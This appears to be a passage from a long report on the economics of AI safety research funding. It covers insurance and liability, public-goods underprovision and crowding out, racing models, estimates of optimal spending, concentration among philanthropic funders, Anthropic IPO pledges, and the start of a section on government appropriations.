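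American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Trout acknowledges that such cooperation is unusual among insurers.

### When insurance fails to prevent harm

The main obstacle to insuring AI is that developers have little reason to buy insurance against damage they could never pay for. When Trout wrote, the available AI policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. He thinks a specialised insurer for catastrophes is unlikely to appear unless governments make developers buy cover.

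Insurers can also reduce their losses without preventing harm. Trout cites evidence that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help companies hide damaging information after a breach. He therefore prefers *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Strict liability matters even more if one insurer covers the whole industry. When companies are liable only for carelessness, courts tend to judge them against normal practice in their industry. A monopoly insurer might then avoid research that would raise this standard, because its customers would have to meet the higher standard or face more claims. Although a single insurer solves the spillover problem, it could have more reason than competing insurers to avoid such research.

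Some risks are difficult to insure under any arrangement. Asbestos claims arrived decades after workers breathed in the fibres, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour. Insurers also struggle with deliberate harm by criminals and with risks that nobody has thought of. Few had planned for an attack like 11 September 2001 or for the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

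Studies of pollution insurance partly support Trout's focus on catastrophes. Insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse but seems to have reduced rarer, more serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks. AI developers change their products much faster than petrol stations change their tanks, so an AI insurer would have more trouble keeping its inspections and prices up to date.

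### A forecast of the assurance market

The UK's forecast for AI assurance, a broad category of services that check whether AI systems work as intended and follow the rules, shows how hard it can be to check a prediction about this market. In 2024, the UK government estimated that 524 British firms sold such services and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up). It predicted that this could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035.

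Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the analysis, wrote in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* that the market would reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many barriers remained. The government presented the same figure as what the market could achieve if the UK realised its opportunities for growth. If the market did reach that size, it would therefore be unclear whether government policy had made any difference.

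The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* later raised the market's potential size in 2035 to more than £18.8 billion if barriers fall, but gave no new starting figure. The original forecast implies growth of about 18% a year from 2024, which would make the market worth about £1.4 billion by 2026. The later forecast implies growth of about 30% a year, which would make it worth about £1.7 billion. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still used the 2024 value alongside the higher forecast, so it doesn't show which forecast the market is following.

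The number of specialised firms appears to have grown from 17 in a 2023 analysis to 84 in the 2024 count, according to BCS's *What is AI assurance*, though some of the increase may come from a wider search rather than new firms. The 84 specialists produced only about £360 million of the £1.01 billion total. The rest came from firms that also do other work, so the total depends on how much of their work counts as assurance. Counting 30% more of their work would look like a year of growth at the original forecast's rate.

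Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of research on catastrophic risks, because assurance includes ordinary checks for errors, bias and legal compliance. A forecaster interested in safety research would need a separate count of it, made the same way each year.

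## Why safety research without a buyer is underfunded

A laboratory that publishes safety research pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably stop long before the research stops being worthwhile to society.

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good, such as published safety research, is efficient. The value of an extra dollar of research is the sum of what it is worth to everyone who can use it. The efficient amount ($G$) is the point where that sum equals the cost:

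$$\sum_i \text{marginal benefit}_i(G) = \text{marginal cost}(G)$$

A payer who acts alone counts only one term of the sum.

### A shared stock of research

Suppose five laboratories can all use the same safety research, and each values it at $v \ln G$, where $v$ is $100 million and $G$ is total spending on the research. Each doubling of that spending is then worth about $69 million to each laboratory, and one more dollar is worth $v/G$ to each.

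Each laboratory keeps adding money while its own benefit from another dollar, $v/G$, is above $1, so the five laboratories stop at a total of $100 million, or $20 million each if they split it evenly. At that point, another dollar of research would give them $5 in combined benefits. The best total for the five together is $500 million, where $5v/G$ equals 1.

Each laboratory would pay $80 million more at the joint optimum and get about $161 million more in benefits. But an agreement to pay that much would be hard to keep, because any of the five could save $100 million by paying nothing while the other four each paid $100 million, and would lose only about $22 million in benefits.

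The $500 million still doesn't include the research's value to people outside the laboratories. If outsiders together valued the research at $2 billion times $\ln G$, the efficient amount would be $2.5 billion, and the laboratories would be funding 4% of it.

Spending can also be a misleading guide to what laboratories value. If one of the five valued the research 20% more than the others did, it would fund $120 million of it and the other four would pay nothing. Their budgets might suggest that those four thought the research was worthless, even though the next dollar of it would be worth 83 cents to each of them.

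### When a gift replaces other money

Now suppose a donor gives $30 million to the same research. The laboratories still want a total of $100 million, so they cut their own spending to $70 million and the total doesn't change. Economists call this *crowding out*. The donor has in effect given the laboratories $30 million to spend on something else, possibly capability research. Only a gift of more than $100 million would increase the total, and a $150 million gift would increase it by $50 million.

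Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved the related and more general result that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total they contribute unchanged. If $15 million moved from one laboratory to another, the first would cut its contribution from $20 million to $5 million and the second would raise its own from $20 million to $35 million. The same reasoning applies if a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the research they were already funding.

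This neutrality result needs strong assumptions, which Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Contributors must care about the total amount of research, regardless of who pays for it. The redistribution can't involve anyone who wasn't contributing, or take more from a contributor than it was giving. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality also fails if contributors consider how their choices affect the relative prices of other goods. Large AI companies might well do this, since they buy enough chips to affect the price. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

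A gift from outside the group differs slightly from a redistribution because it makes the laboratories richer overall. The extra wealth has no effect in the example, where a laboratory's wealth doesn't change how much it values research. If each laboratory instead wanted to put 10 cents of every extra dollar into the research, the $30 million gift would raise total research funding by about $650,000.

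The most important assumption is probably that contributors don't care who pays. A laboratory may also want credit for its own papers, which a donor's gift can't provide. Suppose this credit is worth $20 million times the logarithm of the laboratory's own spending. The five laboratories would then spend $200 million in total, and they would cut about $14 million in response to a $30 million gift, offsetting less than half of it.

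### Crowding out in practice

Most evidence on crowding out comes from government grants to charities, and it is hard to interpret because need can attract both grants and private donations. After a natural disaster, for example, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if the grants attracted the donations.

Andreoni's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* summarises studies that try to deal with this problem. In an early one, Abigail Payne found that private donations fell by about half the amount of the grant. Andreoni and Payne later found that they fell by about 75% of the grant among more than 8,000 American charities, and by close to 100% among more than 13,000 Canadian ones. Most of the fall came from charities doing less fundraising after they received a grant. Canadians who gave directly, rather than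 through events such as gala dinners, gave more, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality.

British lottery grants provide a cleaner comparison. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications, including cases where a panel had given two charities similar scores but only one received a grant. The grants increased charities' total income, and small charities showed the strongest signs of attracting extra money from other sources. The effect lasted well beyond the year of the grant.

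Estimates of how government support affects donations seem to depend heavily on the study's method. The meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) reports that an extra $1 of government support reduces donations by an average of $0.64 in experiments, but is associated with a $0.06 increase in other data. Experiments make the trade-off between one's own gift and someone else's unusually obvious, while the other studies may not fully remove the Red Cross problem. The true figure could easily be somewhere in between.

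None of these studies examined AI companies' research budgets. The findings on fundraising probably apply best to safety nonprofits, because a group with one large grant has less reason to look for others. A donor's grant to a university group seems less likely to make a company cut its reliability team. But the company might cut research that overlaps closely with the donor's project, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add the grant to the company's existing budget to estimate total funding.

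### How competition affects safety spending

The laboratories in the example lose nothing when another laboratory uses their research. Real companies also have to worry about falling behind competitors, because the chips and staff they use for safety could have been used to build a better model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

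*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much compute to put into capability research. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would wipe out all three laboratories' stakes, but each laboratory counts only its own loss. Arriving early also improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

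In Gan's main scenario, the laboratories race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would put half their compute into capability research, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard.

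Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the model is mainly about speed, but it gives a reason to doubt that bigger safety budgets can make up for a race. If every laboratory in the model kept racing but put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%.

Taking extra safety compute from capability research instead of from customers delays new models, which also gives safety researchers more time. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that customers lose less this way when research uses more than about 64% of compute. Anthropic is past that point, according to its accounts, but if it took the compute from capability research, it would fall behind any rival that didn't do the same. A company in a race may prefer to take the compute from customers, or not to add safety compute at all.

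Shared danger can instead make companies more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

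Firms can be willing to accept a high risk of disaster. Suppose their profits would grow at 20% a year if both raced, and at 10% if both kept to the pace of safety research. In a simple version of the model with a constant risk of disaster, both firms would earn more by racing as long as that risk was below about 10% a year. They would race even if they trusted each other completely, because the model includes only their profits and not the harm a disaster would do to others.

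In this model, faster safety progress also makes it easier for firms to keep holding back. Safety research could therefore reduce danger directly and also reduce what firms give up by holding back. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Experimental evidence on racing is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the participant's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe move, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis.

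In a later exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so or if they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was fairly robust, but the effect of being behind was weaker and depended on the statistical model. The setback hurt only the person who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a shared danger would have made people more careful.

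### How much society should spend

Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* what the United States should pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per head (about $85,000).

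That figure is willingness to pay, and the right amount to spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% that arrives after ten years. It also assumes that half of that risk is unavoidable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

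| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Counting one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective spending can reduce the best budget, as in the 80% case, because less money is needed to do most of the job.

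The result is less robust than the table makes it look, since the table changes one assumption at a time and never by much. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline buys about $3 of benefits. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents of benefits, so the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in about a third of them.

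The results in which optimal spending is zero depend partly on Jones's assumption about how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In his formula, the first billion dollars removes only slightly more risk than the second. In the five-laboratory example, the first dollars are by far the most valuable, so some spending is always worthwhile. If AI safety has a few cheap and very useful projects, the case for funding them is much stronger than the case for spending 15.8% of GDP.

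American GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so 1% would be about $290 billion a year, or around 160 times what donors are expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Safety researchers may not be able to use that much money well. Jones compares his AI budget with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States "spent" during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through lost economic activity. A large part of his budget could likewise be the cost of developing AI more slowly rather than grants for research.

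In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different method and reach a similarly large number. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is near the bottom of experts' estimates. They conclude that there is colossal underinvestment in AI safety. But their figure is what society should be willing to give up to remove the risk completely, so the conclusion follows only if extra spending would reduce the risk.

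### Why companies fund some of it anyway

AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe too, and there are only a few large ones. With two laboratories in the example instead of five, the joint optimum would be $200 million, and together they would still fund $100 million, which is half of the optimum instead of a fifth. An accident at one company could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's, so each company has a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

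Yet even a very large company bears a tiny share of the worst harms. A 1% risk of extinction would cost Americans about $34 trillion by Jones's method. If Anthropic were worth $1.3 trillion, the same risk would cost its shareholders about $13 billion. The cost to Americans is about 2,600 times as large, and it excludes the rest of the world.

Some founders care about more than their company's value. If each laboratory in the example also counted a tenth of the benefit to everyone else, total spending would rise from $100 million to $340 million, still far below the efficient amount of $2.5 billion. Founders who care a great deal can still misjudge the danger. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry of venture-backed start-ups, and the founders who worry least may build fastest.

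Companies also publish safety research partly to attract recruits, and credit for published work doubled total spending in the example.

These two motives lead to different predictions about crowding out. A founder who cares only about results has good reason to move money elsewhere when a donor funds the same project. A company that wants recruits has less reason to do so, because someone else's papers won't attract recruits to the company.

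Several kinds of work would still lack funding even if all these motives were strong. Replications, negative results and the upkeep of shared tools and datasets get little attention. Research on how different companies' agents behave together requires access to rivals' models, and no single company is responsible for the outcome. Helping hospitals or water companies defend themselves against AI-enabled attacks mostly benefits people who will never buy a model. A company may also hesitate to fund research that could show its main type of product is unsafe to release, however much its founders care about safety. Prizes, purchase commitments and spending rules could get some of this work funded, but the companies' own motives probably won't.

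### Safety work that also speeds up capabilities

Safety work that also has commercial value is easier to fund, but it may not reduce danger overall. Critics of training models on human preferences argue that the method did more harm than good because it made AI more profitable, which sped up the development of dangerous systems.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the early work had done more good than harm. He agreed that it made AI more useful and profitable, but thought that avoiding it would mostly have delayed progress and led to a more sudden jump later. The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the early work. If other researchers would have found the method within months, the early work sped up capabilities very little. Its safety value also depends on whether the method will help with much more capable models, which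 nobody can test yet.

In Gan's racing scenario, the 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) of 1.39. Finishing a month sooner adds about 0.08 to that hazard. An extra month's worth of safety progress at the start would reduce all later danger by about 8%, or roughly 0.11. A project that sped up capabilities by a month would therefore have to contribute roughly three weeks' worth of safety progress to break even.

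For most projects, nobody can estimate either number with much confidence. It can be difficult to tell whether a project improved safety at all. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety tests correlate closely with a model's general capabilities, so a company could report progress on those tests by training a more capable model.

Companies have their own reasons to keep funding work that is useful for both safety and business, so a donor's money probably adds less there than in research that companies neglect. A company's safety budget could also grow quickly through such work while research that nobody can sell gets no more money than before.

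## How donors fund safety research

Donors pay for much of the safety research that companies have little reason to fund. About nine tenths of the money expected in 2026 comes through three organisations. The table breaks down the totals in the July 2026 funder bulletin, about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
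| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | About $1 billion | Public grants from two funds; the 2026 figure is an inference from the total |
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60 million | About $350 million | A staff member's figure; twice the rise in a running total over six months |
| OpenAI Foundation | None counted | About $250 million | A guess from its announced grants and overall plans |
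| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | About $30 million or less | Up to $100 million | An inference from its growth; a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million to $40 million | $20 million to $40 million | Its typical recent giving; its own plan |

The 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving is roughly what remains of the $1.8 billion after subtracting everyone else's amounts. It is consistent with the bulletin's finding that Coefficient Giving was more than doubling its donations, but any error in the other rows would change this figure.

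Longview's 2026 figure may be too high. At the end of 2025, its website listed a total of $89 million directed to reducing AI risk since 2018. By June 2026, the total was $266 million. If Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025 alone, that leaves less than $29 million for the previous seven years. That is possible, but the December total may have been out of date, in which case some of the apparent increase in 2026 happened earlier.

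Some money also appears twice on the list. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, planned to give about $20 million in its first round, but part of that comes from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund other organisations listed.

A common way to measure concentration is to take each funder's share of the total ($s_i$) and calculate

$$\text{effective number of funders} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

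On a measure of how evenly funding is spread, where four equal funders would score 4, AI safety scores about 1.8 for 2025 and about 2.7 for 2026, as Coefficient Giving's share falls from 73% to roughly 56%. Individual organisations can depend on Coefficient Giving even more. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that many safety groups got around 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. That foundation, run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

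A nonprofit with many funders can still depend on a few sources of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. One is Coefficient Giving, and another is a Georgetown University research centre that started in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which then had a different name. A third is a fund backed by an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI is probably still safer with five funders than with one, but the announcement doesn't show how much each gave.

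### From shares to research

Most of the potential new money is in Anthropic shares. Before it can pay for research, the owners have to be free to sell or donate the shares, and they have to keep their promises to give and choose AI safety over other causes. Someone then has to choose the grants, and the recipients have to hire people.

The value of the shares changes quickly. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the $83 share price in the company's stock market debut on 19 November 2026. The shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* put the figure at $113 billion. At the company's valuation in February, the pledges were worth about $38 billion.

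Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on Thursday, its first day of trading (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), and at $88.91 on Friday (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). At those prices, the pledges were worth about $131 billion on Thursday and $120 billion on Friday. The drop of about $11 billion was about six times what donors are expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

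Anthropic employees had few chances to sell their shares before the listing. In a 2025 buyback, staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Employees now hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

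Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate, giving three for every share from longer-serving employees and one for every share from newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. About half of its employees take part in donation matching, Olson reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Main uncertainty |
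|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.36 billion | $112 billion | The pledges aren't legally binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | 550 million | $46 billion | Employees have to donate first |
| Employees' own pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | This is a press estimate |

The total is about $249 billion, a sixth of Anthropic's value at the listing. The $156 billion in UA.News' headline is lower because it leaves out the founders' pledges, even though it uses a higher share price of about $95.

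Sceptics doubt that the founders will give away close to 80%, because few billionaires who make such promises keep them. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". One sceptic offered even odds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give away less than $1 billion before June 2027.

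There are reasons to expect more from these founders than from typical billionaires. Amodei was donating to charity as a graduate student and wrote about it in 2010. Founders also often keep shares to keep control, but these founders' 50.1% of the ordinary votes comes from a separate special share, which Anthropic describes as having no economic value. They could therefore give away most of their ordinary shares without losing much control. The pledges are still not binding, and a founder could wait decades to honour one.

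### Choosing a cause

The Public Benefit Fund probably won't pay for much safety research. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it will keep research on AI safety and interpretability in-house because that work also has commercial value. It suggests using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

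UA.News describes $200 million for research on AI and jobs as the fund's first commitment, but in its statement Anthropic presents it as money it had already committed. The fund could grow, since the board may add 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the company had not yet explained how the fund would be governed.

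The founders and employees have more freedom, and AI safety is only one of the causes they might fund. KSL mentions global health, animal welfare and a children's savings scheme that at least one founder was expected to support within weeks. Even Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, and GiveWell recommends mostly global health charities.

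Choosing a cause can also take years. Many donors use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give a tax deduction immediately and let the donor recommend grants later. These accounts held more than $326 billion in the United States in 2024, and over a third make no grants in a typical year. Adam Nash told the Associated Press that young AI workers would give faster. He may be right, but he runs a company that provides these accounts, so he has a business reason to be optimistic.

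### A forecast of the founders' giving

A rough forecast multiplies the value of the founders' pledges ($V$) by the fraction they actually give ($r$), the fraction of that for AI safety ($s$) and the fraction paid out each year ($d$):

$$\text{yearly AI safety grants} = V \times r \times s \times d$$

If the founders give away half of the $112 billion, direct a tenth of that to AI safety and pay out a tenth of the safety money each year, AI safety will receive $560 million a year. These fractions are guesses, so the table varies them one at a time.

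| Input | Guess | Plausible range | Yearly grants across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pledged shares | $112 billion | $56 billion to $224 billion | $280 million to $1.1 billion |
| Fraction actually given | 50% | 10% to 90% | $112 million to $1 billion |
| Fraction for AI safety | 10% | 1% to 40% | $56 million to $2.2 billion |
| Fraction paid out each year | 10% | 5% to 20% | $280 million to $1.1 billion |

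Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, so the input with the widest range matters most. That is the fraction going to AI safety, which varies by a factor of 40. Forecasters of safety grants therefore give news about the share price more attention than it deserves. A founder's first few large gifts would be much more informative.

The ranges also combine into a very wide forecast. If each has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed (so that doubling is as likely as halving), the combined 90% range runs from about $20 million to $2.3 billion a year. The choice of cause accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty, measured as variance in the logarithm. The median is about $210 million, well below $560 million, because two of the ranges extend much further below the original guess than above it. But the inputs probably aren't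 independent. If AI shares crashed, the founders might also give away a smaller fraction of what was left.

How long the money lasts depends on how the value of the unspent shares changes. If their value stayed flat and the founders paid out a tenth of the remaining money each year, annual grants would fall from $560 million in the first year to $367 million in the fifth and $217 million in the tenth. If the shares' value grew by more than about 11% a year, the grants would grow.

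Nan Ransohoff's estimate from May 2026 is $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes. The lower figure is 66 times the $560 million in the example, though both assume that a tenth of the money is paid out each year. She counts $370 billion of assets, 3.3 times the founders' pledges, because she includes other donors such as Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation. The remaining factor of 20 comes from the example's assumptions that half of the promised money never arrives and that nine tenths of the rest goes to other causes.

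Under the example's other assumptions, Ransohoff's $37 billion works out to about $1.9 billion a year for AI safety, enough to roughly double the 2026 total.

### Whether the field can use the money

*Absorptive capacity* is how much money a field can spend well, given its people, organisations and grantmakers. In AI safety, the shortage of grantmakers has received the most attention. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated that between 30 and 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they distribute $1.8 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million.

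Coefficient Giving's technical safety team offers some evidence that hiring grantmakers helps. The team tripled in size in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Hazell reported that the expected impact of each dollar stayed about the same, which suggests that the team had been missing good projects. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of those from 2025 are too recent to have produced much research.

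Luke Muehlhauser, also of Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker there to distribute more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, distributing another $560 million a year would take up to 19 new grantmakers. Hiring that many seems achievable within a couple of years, although good candidates are often busy doing research or running organisations.

The number of grantmakers a fund needs depends partly on the size of its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, has historically made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth only about $6 million altogether. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025, worth far more. A funder in a hurry will probably make large grants to established organisations, so a sudden inflow of money could favour the topics those organisations already study.

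Recipients also need people to hire. Donors are expected to give about 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the safety workforce was growing by 20% to 30% a year in the latest count. If both trends held, funding per person would rise to about two and a half times its 2025 level. Some of the increase could usefully pay for compute, which has been scarce outside the large companies. The rest might raise salaries or go unspent.

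The expected boom in donations may not have reached safety groups yet. In online discussions of it earlier in 2026, several people who worked in global health and nuclear security said they hadn't seen any new donors and that some charities were close to shutting down. These are anecdotes from other causes, but they are a reason not to count expected donations as money already received.

### Giving before the new money arrives

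Some donors have concluded that they should give now, before Anthropic's shareholders do. Suppose a safety group receives $1 million this year and expects $10 million next year. A donor's $100,000 would increase this year's budget by 10% but next year's by only 1%. If equal percentage increases are equally valuable, the donation does ten times as much good this year. Early money can also help the group hire managers and set up systems, so it can use the later money well.

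The main objection is that the new money might not come. If the group still received $1 million next year, waiting would be no worse than giving now. If an AI crash also ruined its existing donors and cut its budget to $250,000, a dollar next year would be worth four times as much as a dollar today. The donor should then compare today's dollar with the average value of next year's, where $q$ is the chance of the crash and the group otherwise gets its $10 million:

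$$0.1(1-q) + 4q$$

This is below 1 when $q$ is less than about 23%, so giving now is better in that range. At the one-in-ten estimate of an AI crash mentioned earlier, a dollar given today would be about twice as valuable as one given next year. A cautious donor could also give now and ask the group to keep part of the money in reserve.

### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 is the clearest case of concentrated safety funding that stopped. When the fund opened that February, it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year across all its causes, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Grantmakers were scarce, so the fund gave more than 100 outsiders their own grant budgets, which let it move quickly with a small staff.

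This solved the absorptive capacity problem, but all those grantmakers still depended on one cryptocurrency business, FTX. In November, as FTX ran out of cash, the fund's leaders resigned together and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX went bankrupt the next day. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

The promise of funding had encouraged people to leave other jobs and start safety projects, including some who had been earning money to donate it. After the collapse, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before, so good projects found it harder to get funding. Nobody has a reliable count of the people affected, though one guess is in the hundreds.

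A forecaster could have seen the danger to the Future Fund without predicting the fraud at FTX, because young companies often fail and the fund had no large endowment to keep it going if its parent company did. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has real customers, published accounts and shares that anyone can buy. But a founder's promise to donate shares still leaves safety groups exposed to a fall in the share price. If the founder sold the shares early and put the cash in a foundation, that money would remain even if Anthropic collapsed.

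Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. There is little sign of this in AI safety, where one organisation still provided nearly three quarters of the money in 2025.

### Donors who own AI shares

Funders are less independent of one another than a simple count implies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was another early investor. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Together, these donors account for roughly 70% of the money expected in 2026, so a fall in AI share prices could reduce most of it at once. Observer describes a similar overlap in other causes, where many of the people speeding up AI also pay to manage its effects.

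Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to KSL. This reduces their conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its ability to make grants depends on Anthropic's success.

Critics worry that these ties will also affect which work gets funded. They expect people who made their money at Anthropic to share its view that companies can make advanced AI safe with enough technical research. Such donors would pay for more researchers to work with AI companies and give little to groups that campaign against the companies or want to halt development. Researchers who hope for grants might also become reluctant to criticise Anthropic.

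Tax and company rules could also steer money toward research and away from political work, even if donors had no bias. American private foundations can't fund election campaigns, and they face tight limits on supporting lobbying. Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for either. Matching schemes usually cover only ordinary charities. If Anthropic's does too, an employee with a three-to-one match can spend $1 to give a research charity $4 or a lobbying group $1. Even without the tax deduction for charitable gifts, the employee would prefer lobbying only if they thought it was more than four times as valuable per dollar.

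One reply is that technical research is worth funding even if nobody knows whether it will succeed. Another is that other donors can preserve the overall balance by changing what they fund. Someone who used to fund research could leave it to Anthropic's employees and support advocacy instead, which would be a useful kind of crowding out. Coefficient Giving has encouraged independent donors to fill gaps like this. It estimated that the projects it recommends to them are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund some of them.

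Tallinn is the best counterexample to the critics' prediction. Although he helped finance Anthropic, his funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees that can veto projects. But he was already worried about AI before he invested in the company, so his giving may not predict that of employees whose fortunes and careers both come from it.

The critics are probably right about the first few years. TechCrunch's interviews, as reported by UA.News, suggest that much of the employees' money will go to safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. The matching scheme also favours charities that can accept large gifts quickly. The longer-term effect is harder to predict, because employees can leave Anthropic, sell their shares and change their minds about the company. Grants from former employees to groups that openly oppose Anthropic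 would be the clearest evidence that money from Anthropic can support its critics.

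## How governments fund AI safety research

Governments can fund safety research that has no buyer, and their budgets depend much less on AI share prices than AI safety donors' fortunes do. But public funding is slow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that in mid-June 2026 the US government was still reviewing how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses its AI testing centre, would spend its money for the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

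### From political priority to renewal

Public funding usually starts with a political priority, such as a prime minister's promise to make AI safer. In the United States, the president then asks Congress for money, committees in the House and Senate write their own versions of the budget, and Congress must agree on a single version for the president to sign. The resulting *appropriation* allows an agency to spend a given amount. Congress can also *authorise* a programme, setting its purpose and a suggested budget without providing any money.

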